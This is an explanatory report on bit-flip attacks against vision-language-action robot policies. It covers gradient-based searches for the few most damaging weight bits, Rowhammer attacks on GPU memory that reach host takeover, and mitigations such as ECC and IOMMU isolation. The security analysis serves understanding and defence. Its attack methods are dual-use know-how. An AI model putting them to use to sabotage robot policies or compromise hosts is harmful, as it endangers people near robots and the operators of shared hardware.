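# Bit-flip attacks on vision-language-action models, and whether the action decoder affects resistance to hardware faults

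## How a robot policy produces movements, and what one flipped bit does to a weight

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", to a robot's movements. Roboticists call the trained model that chooses a robot's actions its policy. A VLA consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in memory as bits. A hardware fault can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and an attacker can sometimes cause such faults deliberately. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker changes a few bits in the weights of a deployed model without altering the camera images, the instruction or the training data.

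Researchers first tried bit-flip attacks on image classifiers. In 2019, flipping only about 11 to 17 bits, chosen by a search for the most damaging ones, ruined a network that hundreds of random flips barely disturbed. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* and describe their attack as the first on a VLA. Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer, a robot policy acts repeatedly, and each movement changes the next camera image, so an error can grow or fade as the task goes on.

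In simulations by Gao and colleagues, some policies failed after 3 well-chosen bit flips and others only after about 100. The two groups have different action decoders. The action decoder, which many papers call the action head, is the last part of a VLA and turns internal features into motor commands. It is harder to tell whether the decoder causes the gap, and framing that question properly requires some arithmetic about decoders and stored numbers.

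### One control step

OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, is a simple example of this cycle. According to the paper that introduced it, *OpenVLA* (2024), a visual encoder divides the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector of features. A small projector converts those vectors into the input format of a language model, Llama 2, which processes the image and instruction as one sequence and outputs seven action tokens: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Software converts the tokens into numbers, the robot's controller carries out the movement, and the cycle repeats with a new camera image. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that OpenVLA receives only the current image. It therefore has no memory of earlier cycles, and an error in one movement affects the next only by changing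 what the camera sees.

One such action takes about 0.24 seconds to generate on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, which is too slow for many robots. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) measured that delay in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* and built a faster version, OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, in a single pass. It predicts eight actions in about 0.07 seconds, and the robot executes all eight before the policy receives another image. π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, predicts 50 actions at once. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that the robots execute 16 or 25 of them, depending on the arm, before the policy runs again. With longer chunks, the policy receives fewer new images per task and has fewer chances to correct a wrong movement.

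### The three decoders

The current observation o consists of the images, the instruction and, in some models, the joint angles. The network computes features h(o) from it.

A token decoder picks each action value from a fixed set of bins, as a language model picks words. OpenVLA takes the range of each action dimension between the 1st and 99th percentile of its training data and divides it into 256 equal bins. For dimension r the network computes a score z(r, c) for every bin c, and the highest score wins:

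a(r) = the value of the bin c with the highest score z(r, c)

If the range runs from −1 to +1, each bin is about 0.008 wide. A fault that shifts the scores slightly does not change the command as long as the same bin still scores highest. If another bin overtakes it, the command jumps to that bin's value, which may be adjacent or at the far end of the range. The model also generates the seven tokens one after another, each feeding into the next, so a wrong first token can corrupt the other six. This kind of binning is the most common way for VLAs to represent actions, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025).

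OpenVLA-OFT has a regression decoder, which outputs continuous action values in one pass. Gao and colleagues write it as a single linear readout:

a = W h(o) + b

In the linear readout a = Wh + b, h is the last features, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. For OpenVLA-OFT, a holds 56 numbers, seven for each of eight actions. Kim and colleagues replaced the language model's output layer with a small four-layer network, and the formula describes only the last layer. If a fault changes h by Δh, the action shifts by WΔh, however small that is, because there is no threshold to cross. Token and regression decoders both produce the action without repeated refinement, so this report calls them direct decoders.

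π0 works differently. Its flow-matching decoder starts from a chunk of random noise, A(0), and moves it to a finished action chunk, A(1), in ten equal denoising steps:

A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o)

Here τ runs from 0 to 1, and v is a velocity, the direction and speed at which the unfinished chunk should move given the observation. Gao and colleagues reverse τ, with noise at 1 and the action at 0, but the process is the same. The action expert, a separate network of about 300 million parameters, computes v. The much larger vision-language backbone processes the images and instruction once per chunk, and the action expert reuses that result at every step.

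The final chunk equals the starting noise plus a tenth of the sum of ten velocities, so a damaged weight in the action expert is used ten times per chunk. The ten resulting errors may point the same way and accumulate, or the later steps, which start from the chunk the earlier steps produced, may move it back towards a sensible action. The formula alone does not determine which happens.

Ten steps are common but not necessary. *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026) also uses ten for a chunk of 50 actions. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) trains a variant of π0.5, a newer relative of π0, that needs only one step because it starts from the last ten executed actions instead of from noise. Removing steps from an ordinary decoder is risky. Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion decoder, a close relative of flow matching, with 50 steps and then ran it with fewer. Its success rate on long simulated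 tasks was 91.0% with 10 steps, 85.7% with 2 and zero with 1.

The same study also compared decoders on healthy hardware, using the same OpenVLA backbone and chunked actions throughout. Average success rates were 90.2% for tokens, 95.3% for regression and 95.4% for diffusion, each over 2,000 simulated attempts. So the choice of decoder makes only a modest difference when the weights are undamaged. Gao and colleagues had no such matched pair for flow matching, because OpenVLA-OFT and π0 differ in size (about 7 billion parameters against 3.3 billion), backbone and pretraining data as well as in decoder. Any of these differences could in principle cause a gap in flip budget (K), the number of flipped bits that an attack uses or needs.

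### A flipped bit in an 8-bit weight

The INT8 format saves memory by storing each weight as an 8-bit integer times a shared scale. For a slightly smaller version of the model, *OpenVLA* lists 16.8 gigabytes of graphics memory in the default 16-bit format and 10.2 with 8-bit weights. Success on a real arm fell from 71.3% to 58.1%, over 80 attempts with each format. The paper attributes the drop to slower computation, since the 8-bit model predicted tokens about as accurately as the 16-bit model on recorded data.

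Gao and colleagues give each row of a weight matrix its own scale s, equal to the largest absolute weight in the row divided by 127. Software divides each weight by s, rounds the result to an integer q, and stores q. When the model runs, the software uses q · s as the weight.

Suppose the scale is 0.002, so the largest weight in the row is 0.254. A stored integer of 10 then represents a weight of 0.02. In binary, 10 is 00001010. Counting from the right, bits 0 to 6 are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and bit 7, the sign bit, is worth −128.

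| Flipped bit | Stored integer | Weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0 | 11 | 0.022 | +0.002 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.016 | −0.004 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.028 | +0.008 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.004 | −0.016 |
| 4 | 26 | 0.052 | +0.032 |
| 5 | 42 | 0.084 | +0.064 |
| 6 | 74 | 0.148 | +0.128 |
| 7 (sign) | −118 | −0.236 | −0.256 |

Flipping the sign bit changes the weight the most. The weight becomes −0.236, which is almost twelve times as large in magnitude and has the opposite sign. This change of 0.256, or 128 times the scale, is the largest that a single INT8 flip can make, and no such flip directly produces an infinite or undefined value. A check for out-of-range values would miss the flip because the largest weight in the row is 0.254.

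This bound limits the change in the weight, but the attacker wants to change the robot's action. In a linear layer, each output is a sum of inputs times weights, so changing a weight by Δ shifts one output by Δ times the input it multiplies. The flip has almost no effect if that input is usually close to zero, but if the input is large in every camera frame and later layers amplify the shift, a change of 0.256 in the weight can alter the motor commands. Experiments therefore distinguish selected flips, which are chosen by a search for the most damaging bits, from random flips, which serve as a control. A model with 7 billion INT8 weights has 56 billion weight bits, so a random flip rarely hits one of the few that strongly affect the action.

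The bound also depends on the scale being intact, because one damaged scale would distort a whole row of weights. Gao and colleagues exclude that case by considering faults only in the stored integers.

### The same flip in floating point

OpenVLA's default format is BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (a power of two) and seven for the fraction. The weight 0.02 is about 1.28 × 2^−6. BF16 adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so −6 becomes 121, or 01111001 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 121 into 249. Subtracting 127 gives an exponent of 122, so the weight becomes 1.28 × 2^122, or about 7 × 10^36.

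Most other flips in that weight are mild. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.02, and the worst of the remaining exponent bits gives 0.32. But flipping the top exponent bit makes nearly any weight enormous, because that bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude. Multiplying a weight of 7 × 10^36 by a moderately large feature overflows to infinity. Subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point value for an undefined result. The NaN then spreads to nearly everything that later layers compute from it.

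Gao and colleagues observed both kinds of damage in OpenVLA-OFT. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight, which they picked for its magnitude, moved the action by 0.306, or 38% of its usual size. The action stayed finite, presumably because normalisation layers inside the network rescale oversized features. Ten or more random flips produced NaNs, which is unsurprising because about one random flip in sixteen lands on a top exponent bit. In INT8, 300 random flips left the action within about 0.004 of the original.

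Unlike floating point, INT8 limits how much one flip can change a weight. That does not necessarily make it safer against an attacker, because software can easily detect a NaN and stop the arm, whereas a corrupted INT8 weight produces ordinary-looking commands that the robot will carry out. Gao and colleagues treat INT8 as the realistic case for robots with small on-board computers, and the rest of their evidence concerns INT8 or coarser formats.

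### Persistent and transient faults

A flip in a stored weight is a persistent fault because the wrong integer stays in memory, and every computation with that weight uses it until someone reloads the model. A transient fault affects one computation and leaves the stored weights correct. It can occur, for example, when the chip's supply voltage dips during a multiplication.

Whether a fault is persistent or transient makes a large difference to a robot. In a task of 200 movements, OpenVLA-OFT, with eight actions per chunk, runs 25 times, and a persistent fault is present in every run. A single transient fault spoils at most one chunk of eight movements. The policy then receives a new image and may recover, unless those movements have already caused a failure it can't undo, such as knocking a cup to the floor. Gao and colleagues study only persistent faults, so their flip budgets don't directly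 measure resistance to transient ones.

### From a wrong action to a failed task

Open-loop deviation is the average distance per step between the faulted model's actions and the clean model's when both receive the same recorded inputs. It is easy to compute and repeatable, but the recorded images don't change when the faulted model makes a mistake. Closed-loop success rate is the share of full task attempts that succeed when the robot carries out the model's actions, so each wrong movement changes the next image.

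Small errors can add up in the second setting. If a fault pushes every movement half a millimetre to the left and nothing corrects it, the hand is 10 centimetres off after 200 steps. If errors of the same size pointed left or right at random, the typical drift would be about 7 millimetres. A persistent fault seems more likely to push in a consistent direction, because the same wrong weight is applied to similar images at each step.

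A working policy can steer back if its training included scenes like its current one, but training often lacks them. Black and colleagues point out that a model trained only on high-quality demonstrations does not learn to recover, because such data rarely contain mistakes. Once errors carry the arm into unfamiliar positions, the outputs tend to get worse, and the arm strays further. Kim and colleagues suggest that chunking reduces this compounding of errors in fault-free policies, which would fit their large gains on long tasks.

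Gao and colleagues report that a faulted token policy deviated by 0.105 per step on recorded images, yet failed all 50 attempts at tasks lasting about 200 steps. They call the deviation modest and conclude that errors compound, which is plausible. But the deviation is larger than it sounds, because they give the usual size of this policy's actions as 0.169. The fault therefore displaced each action by about 62% of a normal movement, and errors that large may cause failure in fewer than 200 steps. Action sizes also differ between policies (0.804 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.638 for π0), so raw deviations are a poor basis for comparing decoders.

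Most of their closed-loop tests run in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with a robot arm and household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and supplied 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. VLA researchers commonly use four suites of ten tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate, but it must tell two identical bowls apart by their positions. LIBERO-Object uses a different object in each task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-Long is a subset of the larger LIBERO-100 collection. Each of its instructions combines two to four basic actions, according to *NS-VLA* (2026).

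An attempt succeeds if every goal condition holds in the simulator, such as the bowl being on the plate, before time runs out. Otherwise it fails. Time limits vary between studies; *MiniWAM* (2026) allows 400 steps, or 700 for LIBERO-Long. An arm that freezes and an arm that knocks everything off the table both score zero, so the success rate measures lost function but is a poor measure of danger.

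The papers also differ in sample size. *MiniWAM* and Kim and colleagues run 500 attempts per suite, while Gao and colleagues mostly run 30 to 50 per condition. At 95% confidence, zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.1%, and zero in 30 with up to 11.6%. Samples of this size are large enough to establish a collapse but too small to rank two partly damaged policies. Clean scores also differ across papers. Kim and colleagues list 96.8% for a fine-tuned π0 on LIBERO-Spatial, whereas Gao and colleagues' undamaged π0 succeeded in 60% of attempts in one experiment on that suite and 70% in another. Gao and colleagues attribute such variation to small and differing subsets of tasks, and they compare each attack with clean runs on the same subset.

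## Rowhammer on graphics memory: can an attacker flip the bits of a deployed model?

Gao and colleagues change the stored integers in software and then run the altered model. An attacker who cannot write to those integers needs a physical way to change them. The most studied method is Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

Computer memory holds each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory controller refreshes every row many times a second by reading it and writing it back. To read data, the controller must activate the whole row that holds it, and each activation slightly disturbs the charge in the neighboring rows. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that it reads as the opposite value. The next refresh writes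 the wrong value back, so the error persists. The attacker accesses only their own memory, which lies beside the victim's.

DeepHammer (2020) applied this technique to neural networks stored in a computer's main memory. According to Gao and colleagues, it mapped the weak cells of DDR3 and DDR4 chips and then flipped a chain of bits in targeted weights. However, large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have separate memory of a different type.

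### The first flips on a graphics card

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. GPUs had been harder to attack because NVIDIA does not disclose how addresses map to rows, so an attacker can't easily tell which rows are neighbours. A GPU also takes about four times as long as a CPU to read memory, and GDDR6 refreshes its rows more often, so an attacker can activate a row fewer times between refreshes. The memory also appears to have a defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The team inferred the layout from small differences in access time, used the GPU's parallelism to raise the activation rate, and overwhelmed the tracker by activating more rows than it can follow.

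With error-correcting code (ECC) switched off, Lin and colleagues obtained 8 flips in four banks, which are independently addressed blocks of memory. Testing each bank took about 30 hours. The four banks make up only about 1% of the card's 48 gigabytes, so the rest could yield more flips. The same methods produced no flips on a laptop RTX 3080, which also has GDDR6, or on an A100 server card, which has another type of memory. Lin and colleagues suggest that variation between chips, different defences or hidden error correction may explain this, but they could not isolate the cause.

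They then attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point (FP16) weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on one card. The attacker found a weak cell in its own memory and released that memory, and the victim's program then loaded a model into it. The team tried four weak cells, shifting each model to 50 random positions per cell and reporting the largest drop in accuracy. Flips in two of the cells reduced ImageNet accuracy from between 57% and 80% to 0.12% or less, while flips in the other two lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

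The damage depended on where the weak cell fell within a weight. The two harmless cells lined up with the fraction, while the two damaging cells lined up with the top exponent bit, where a flip turns an FP16 weight of 0.02 into about 1,300. None of the weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, and the attack did little damage to models in that format.

For one of the damaging cells, eight random positions were enough to remove over 99% of the original accuracy, averaged over the five models, so the attacker did not have to target a particular weight. An INT8 policy is a harder target, because 300 random flips barely changed OpenVLA-OFT's actions. The damage to an INT8 model also depends on which bit flips. Three of the eight weak cells fell on the lowest bit of a byte, where a flip changes an INT8 weight by the smallest possible amount, and only one fell on the sign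 bit. GPUHammer shows that an attacker can corrupt a model on a GPU, but its accuracy losses are poor evidence of how much an attack would damage an INT8 robot policy.

### From damaged weights to control of the computer

Three attacks published in 2026 targeted page tables instead of model weights. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, and it normally keeps one program from accessing another's data. If a flip redirects one entry to the page table itself, the attacker can edit further entries and reach any location in memory.

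GDDRHammer and GeForge both used such access to take over the host, the computer that contains the graphics card. Both required the host to have its IOMMU off, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU may read or write. GeForge corrupted the page directory, one level above the table that GDDRHammer attacked. It also extended the threat to a consumer card, the RTX 3060, with 1,171 flips compared with 202 on the workstation card, according to a description reproduced in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on. After corrupting the page tables, it exploited memory-safety flaws in the GPU driver, according to *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team.

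All three still produced few flips by the standards of attacks on main memory. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, changed that by concentrating much more of the activity on the rows beside the victim's. They also compiled the earlier counts for the RTX A6000 with ECC off, scaled up from the banks each team tested:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
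| GPUHammer | 16 | Damage to another user's model |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host, even with ECC on |

The RTX A5000 was even more vulnerable, with about 377,000 flips per gigabyte. With ECC off, the complete takeover took about a minute on each of four workstation cards, compared with between 7 minutes and 22 hours using GPUHammer's methods. In the team's tests, the GPUThor technique produced no flips on cards with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6.

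These page-table attacks let an attacker write anywhere in GPU memory, so the attacker would not need to hammer a VLA's weights. One well-placed flip in a page table would let the attacker overwrite 3 weights or 300 with about the same effort, and the number of flips needed to break a policy would then be a poor measure of how hard it is to sabotage. This is an inference from the access these attacks obtained, since they did not target a robot policy. An attacker with full control of the host could also send false motor commands directly, so the main reason to alter the weights would be to make the sabotage look like an ordinary malfunction.

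### Error correction and NVIDIA's advice

ECC stores extra bits that let the memory detect and repair a limited number of flips. On the A6000, one extra byte appears to protect each 16 bytes of data. The code can repair one flip in those 16 bytes and detect two, but three flips can produce the same error pattern as one, causing it to change the wrong bit. Operators often leave ECC off because it takes up memory and slows the card.

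All eight of GPUHammer's bit flips were isolated, so ECC would have corrected them. In response, NVIDIA urged customers to enable system-level ECC in a July 2025 advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2025), and noted that the risk varies with the memory device, the platform and its settings.

GPUThor showed that Nvidia's advice to turn on ECC is insufficient. With ECC off, the four cards together had 387 double flips and 2 triple flips within 16-byte blocks. Most of the double flips and both triple flips were on the A5000. The team could turn on ECC only on the A6000, because it rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not offer the setting. On the A6000, four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that silently corrupted data. The silent error gave the attacker control of the host even with the IOMMU on. Some of the detected errors gave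 the same control with the IOMMU off, because the GPU kept running briefly before it shut down. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes success against ECC on all four cards, but the researchers tested ECC only on the A6000.

A detected error is also a problem, because it stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. Under sustained attack, the A6000 had about one such error an hour. A robot whose policy ran on that card would stop receiving new actions, possibly in the middle of a movement.

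ECC still protects well against the attack that Gao and colleagues simulate. Their search flips at most one bit per weight, and each 16-byte block holds sixteen INT8 weights. ECC repairs every flip unless several of the chosen weights fall in the same block. To corrupt a weight silently, an attacker would need at least three weak cells in one block, and tests on four banks of the A6000 found one such error. With ECC on, attacking the page tables is therefore more realistic than corrupting weights directly, so the IOMMU is important as well.

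NVIDIA recommends both in its notice of 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for researchers, summarises the notice for its members, advising them to enable ECC, enforce IOMMU isolation, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. OSG warns that neither ECC alone nor a driver update is a complete mitigation.

### Hitting a chosen bit

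Gao and colleagues note that earlier demonstrations, including GPUHammer's 8 flips, produced a number of flips comparable to the 1 to 5 that stop their direct-decoder policies. They do not claim that an attacker could deliver the roughly 100 to 300 flips needed to stop their flow-matching policies. By count alone, GPUThor exceeds both requirements, with between 18,000 and 94,000 flips in four banks of each card.

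A Rowhammer attacker cannot choose which cells are weak, so the number of flips is the wrong measure. To flip a particular bit, the attacker needs a weak cell exactly where that bit is stored, and the cell must flip in the required direction. A cell that only flips from 0 to 1 cannot change a bit that is already 1.

On the A5000, the most vulnerable card, GPUThor flipped about one bit in 23,000. Suppose an attack needs to flip three particular bits, the model sits in memory as a single block, and weak cells are scattered at random. The chance that a given position puts all three bits on weak cells is about 1 in 12 trillion, before considering whether each cell flips in the needed direction. For a single chosen bit the chance is about 1 in 23,000, and an attacker who can try many positions might succeed. Under these assumptions, each additional chosen bit makes a match about 23,000 times less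 likely.

Attackers have ways around this. Software may load a model in several pieces, and an attacker who can influence where each piece goes could match the bits in each piece to weak cells separately. An attacker could also start with a map of the weak cells and look for damaging bits among them. An INT8 model with 7 billion weights would cover about 2.5 million weak cells at the A5000's rate, or about 100 at GPUHammer's rate. Unwanted flips in the same rows would matter little in an INT8 model.

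The published flip counts come from a search that could choose any bit in the linear layers that generate actions. A search limited to weak cells would probably need more flips. How many more depends on whether a policy has thousands of bits that are nearly as damaging as the worst three, or only a few. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the device, the model's position in memory and the pattern of weak cells determine which bits an attacker can reach.

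An attack that needs 1 to 5 flips therefore looks plausible on a vulnerable GDDR6 card without ECC, but GPUHammer is well short of demonstrating one, because it flipped a single bit in a randomly placed weight. Directly hammering 100 or more chosen weights is much further from what these GPU attacks achieved. Changing that many weights looks practical only with the page-table attack.

### Robot computers

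Many robots carry NVIDIA Jetson boards rather than workstations like these. The main processor and GPU on a Jetson share LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. Results for GDDR6 do not carry over directly to LPDDR because the chips and their defences differ.

Rowhammer can also flip bits in LPDDR memory. *GPUHammer* cites tests in which LPDDR4 cells flipped after about 4,800 activations of a neighbouring row, compared with at least 12,300 on the A6000. It also cites an earlier attack, Grand Pwning Unit, that used a phone's built-in GPU to flip bits in LPDDR3. Like a Jetson's GPU, the phone's GPU shared memory with the main processor. But the phone's memory was an older generation, and even two GDDR6 cards gave opposite results in *GPUHammer*'s tests, so a claim about a particular Jetson board requires a test on that board.

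NVIDIA's 2025 advice to make sure ECC is on also covers Jetson, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, so a robot's builder should check the setting rather than assume it is on. The August 2026 notice also covers NVIDIA's systems-on-chip, which combine a processor and a GPU as Jetson boards do. Their inclusion is a precaution, not evidence that anyone has flipped bits on them.

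A Rowhammer attacker must also run a program on the same computer as the policy. Gao and colleagues assume this, and that the memory lacks effective ECC. Strangers routinely share GPUs in the cloud, but a robot's own computer usually runs only its operator's software, so the attacker would first have to get code onto it. A compromised software package or a downloaded model might provide a way in, and The Next Web names both as risks even for unshared GPUs. Someone standing next to the robot could instead try electromagnetic pulses, which don't require running a program on it.

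The GDDR6 results apply most directly when the policy runs on a workstation or a rented server and sends its actions to the robot over a network. The 8-bit version of OpenVLA would fit on any of the four cards on which GPUThor flipped bits.

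## Three flips that stop OpenVLA: selected faults in token and regression policies

An INT8 model with 7 billion weights has 56 billion bits that an attacker could flip. OpenVLA needs 0.24 seconds to produce one action, so testing every bit one at a time on a single image would take more than 400 years. Attackers therefore estimate how much damage each flip would do and test only the bits with the highest estimates.

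### Ranking bits by gradient

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, introduced this kind of search for image classifiers with low-precision weights. A network's loss measures how wrong its outputs are, and the gradient gives how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Training uses the gradient to lower the loss, but an attacker can use it to raise the loss. One backward pass, a standard calculation in training, produces the gradient for every weight.

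In each round, their search takes one layer at a time, flips the bit with the steepest gradient, records the loss and restores the bit. It then permanently flips whichever of these bits raised the loss most and recomputes the gradients for the next round. On ResNet-18, a classifier with 93 million weight bits, 13 flips reduced accuracy on the ImageNet test from 69.8% to 0.1%, the score expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. A hundred random flips reduced it by less than one percentage point. The attacker needed only 256 sample images and the undamaged network's predictions for them, without any training data or correct labels.

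Recalculating the gradient after every flip takes too much computation for large language models, according to *AttentionBreaker*, a 2025 paper that used an evolutionary search instead. Three flips lowered the score of an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 67.3% to zero on a multiple-choice test, as Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) recount in *BitFlipScope*. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, needed only one flip in the 8-bit weights of the closely related Llama 3.1 to lower its score from 69% to zero. They used the gradient to pick 100 promising bits and then tested each one. Their figures are the best of three runs, scored on 100 questions, so they show that such bits exist but not how easily a typical search finds them.

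A flip budget therefore depends on the search as well as the model. If one search breaks a model with three flips, a better search might need only one. The budgets reported for robot policies have the same limitation.

### Scoring the bits of a robot policy

Gao and colleagues adapted gradient ranking to robots. Their search measures how far a flip would push the robot's action in a chosen direction. By default it adds up all the numbers in the action and looks for flips that raise the sum. The predicted effect of flipping one bit is

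G = g · Δ

where g is the gradient, here the rise in the sum per unit increase in the weight, and Δ is the exact change that the flip makes to the weight. The attacker can calculate Δ from the stored integer and its scale. In terms of loss, the sum with its sign reversed serves as the loss, and the attacker minimises it.

In an invented example, weight A has a stored integer of 10, a scale of 0.002 and a gradient of 0.5. Flipping its sign bit would cause the largest possible change, −0.256, but would lower the sum. The attacker's best flip is bit 6, which raises the weight by 0.128, for a predicted gain of 0.5 × 0.128 = 0.064. Weight B has a stored integer of −20, a scale of 0.001 and a gradient of 8. Flipping its sign bit turns −20 into 108 and also raises the weight by 0.128, but the predicted gain is 8 × 0.128 = 1.024. Both flips change the weight by the same amount, but the flip in B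 should move the action 16 times as far.

The search scores all eight bits of every candidate weight, keeps the highest-scoring bit in each weight, and flips the K bits with the highest scores among those. The candidates include the weights of every linear layer in the transformer that generates the actions, so the search determines which layers to attack. The gradient comes from at most six recorded frames that the evaluation does not use, and one frame was enough to find three flips that stopped OpenVLA.

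With a token decoder, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the winning bin unchanged. For the ranking only, Gao and colleagues therefore replace the winning bin with an average of all the bins, weighted by their probabilities. They then test the flips on the ordinary decoder.

The scores are approximate because a gradient describes small changes, whereas flipping a sign bit makes a large one, and because the search ranks all the bits only once, ignoring how the selected flips affect each other. To check the effect of ranking only once, the team recalculated the ranking after each flip, as Rakin and colleagues had done. Open-loop deviation rose from 0.017 after one flip to 0.090 after two and 0.153 after three, compared with 0.105 for three flips from a single ranking. The single ranking takes less computation but seems, if anything, to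 understate the damage that three flips can do.

The choice of attack objective matters little for this policy. Three flips selected using any of three gradient-based objectives reduced success from 90% to zero, while three flips in weights chosen for their magnitude left it at 90%. Pushing the action values down instead of up left success at 5% over 20 attempts.

Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, every stored weight and scale, and the decoder, and can flip any K bits in the linear layers.

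### Four suites of household tasks

The main experiment attacked the original OpenVLA, which has a token decoder, on the four LIBERO suites:

| Suite | Attempts | Clean success | Flips to reach 0% | Upper 95% limit on success after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 50 | 88.0% | 3 | 7.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | 30 | 80.0% | 5 | 11.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 30 | 83.3% | 2 | 11.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 30 | 50.0% | 1 | 11.6% |

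On LIBERO-Spatial, average success was 90.0% after 300 random flips, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points over five random seeds. Three selected flips do far more damage, so the attack depends on which bits are flipped. The difference is large enough that the small samples hardly affect this conclusion.

The control is limited, however. The results table gives no random-flip figures for the other three suites. Random flips are also spread over a huge network, and many presumably hit low-order bits that barely change a weight. Flipping random sign bits within the most sensitive layer would be a harder test, because it would separate the effect of choosing that layer from the effect of choosing particular weights.

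The samples are too small to rank the suites by their flip budgets. A policy that still succeeded in 5% of attempts would fail all 30 about one time in five. The budget of 2 for LIBERO-Goal could therefore be 3 under a stricter test, and the difference between 2 and 5 may reflect chance or the quality of each search as much as the tasks.

LIBERO-Long is the hardest case to interpret. Gao and colleagues point out that the policy fails after a single flip on this suite, which has the longest tasks, as one would expect if errors build up over time. But the undamaged policy already failed half of those attempts, so it had little margin for error, and a small disturbance could be enough to make it fail even if errors did not accumulate. The drop from 15 successes to none is convincing evidence that the flip damaged the policy, but only weak evidence that accumulating errors caused the failures.

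### Another simulator, and 4-bit weights

The team also attacked the base version of OpenVLA, before any fine-tuning on LIBERO, in SimplerEnv, a benchmark that simulates tasks for Google's robot. When the task was to pick up a drink can, the policy succeeded in 5 of 24 attempts without flips, 0 of 24 after three selected flips, and 7 of 24 after 300 random flips. The drop from 5 to 0 is weak evidence, because a gap of that size would appear about one time in twenty even if the flips had no effect.

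Moving one object near another is a better test, because the undamaged policy succeeded 14 times. It succeeded 3 times after three selected flips, once after five and never after ten. After 300 random flips it succeeded 10 times, a drop that could be due to chance. The paper's headline range of 1 to 5 flips for direct decoders doesn't cover this task, because the policy still succeeded once after five flips. One success is a small difference in practice, but it shows how much the number of flips required depends on defining failure as exactly zero successes.

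These results extend the method to another checkpoint, simulated robot and set of tasks. They are not evidence that one list of bits would work against several policies.

Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 did not help. Clean success was 76.7%, and it fell to 46.7% after one flip and to zero after two. This may be because the worst flip in each weight is slightly larger in the 4-bit format, even though there are fewer bits to attack. If the largest weight in a row is stored as 7, the top of the 4-bit range, flipping a sign bit changes a weight by 8 steps, or about 1.14 times that largest weight. In INT8, where the largest weight is stored as 127, the same flip changes a weight by 128 steps, or about 1.01 times the largest weight.

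### The regression decoder

OpenVLA-OFT, which has a regression decoder, moved even further from its normal actions. Three selected flips produced an open-loop deviation of 0.828 per step, slightly more than the usual action size of 0.804. Ten flips raised the deviation to 1.00 and a hundred to 1.13, so the first three caused most of it. Three hundred random flips caused a deviation of roughly 0.004, little more than the 0.003 caused by converting the weights to INT8.

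Three bit flips shifted the regression policy's actions by about 103% of their usual size and the token policy's by 62%. The regression decoder may be more exposed because an error doesn't have to cross a threshold to change the action. But the gap may also partly reflect a better search for which bits to flip, since the search has an exact gradient for the regression decoder and only an approximate one for the token decoder.

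Gao and colleagues report that one selected flip in OpenVLA-OFT's action head collapsed task success in closed loop, and they describe this decoder as even more fragile than the token decoder. The result is plausible because the action head comes last, so no later layer can reduce an error in it, and the robot carries out eight actions from each faulty chunk before it receives another image. However, they give no trial count, suite or clean success rate. This is much weaker evidence than the 50 attempts behind OpenVLA's three-flip failure, and it cannot support a claim that regression decoders are more fragile than token decoders.

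### Why a deviation of 0.105 ends in failure

After three flips, OpenVLA's actions deviate by 0.105, about 62% of a normal movement at each step. This deviation does the most harm if the errors all point the same way, which is likely because the attack's objective rewards flips that push the action in the same direction on all the calibration frames. A constant push in one direction is a particular problem when the robot must close its fingers around the rim of a bowl.

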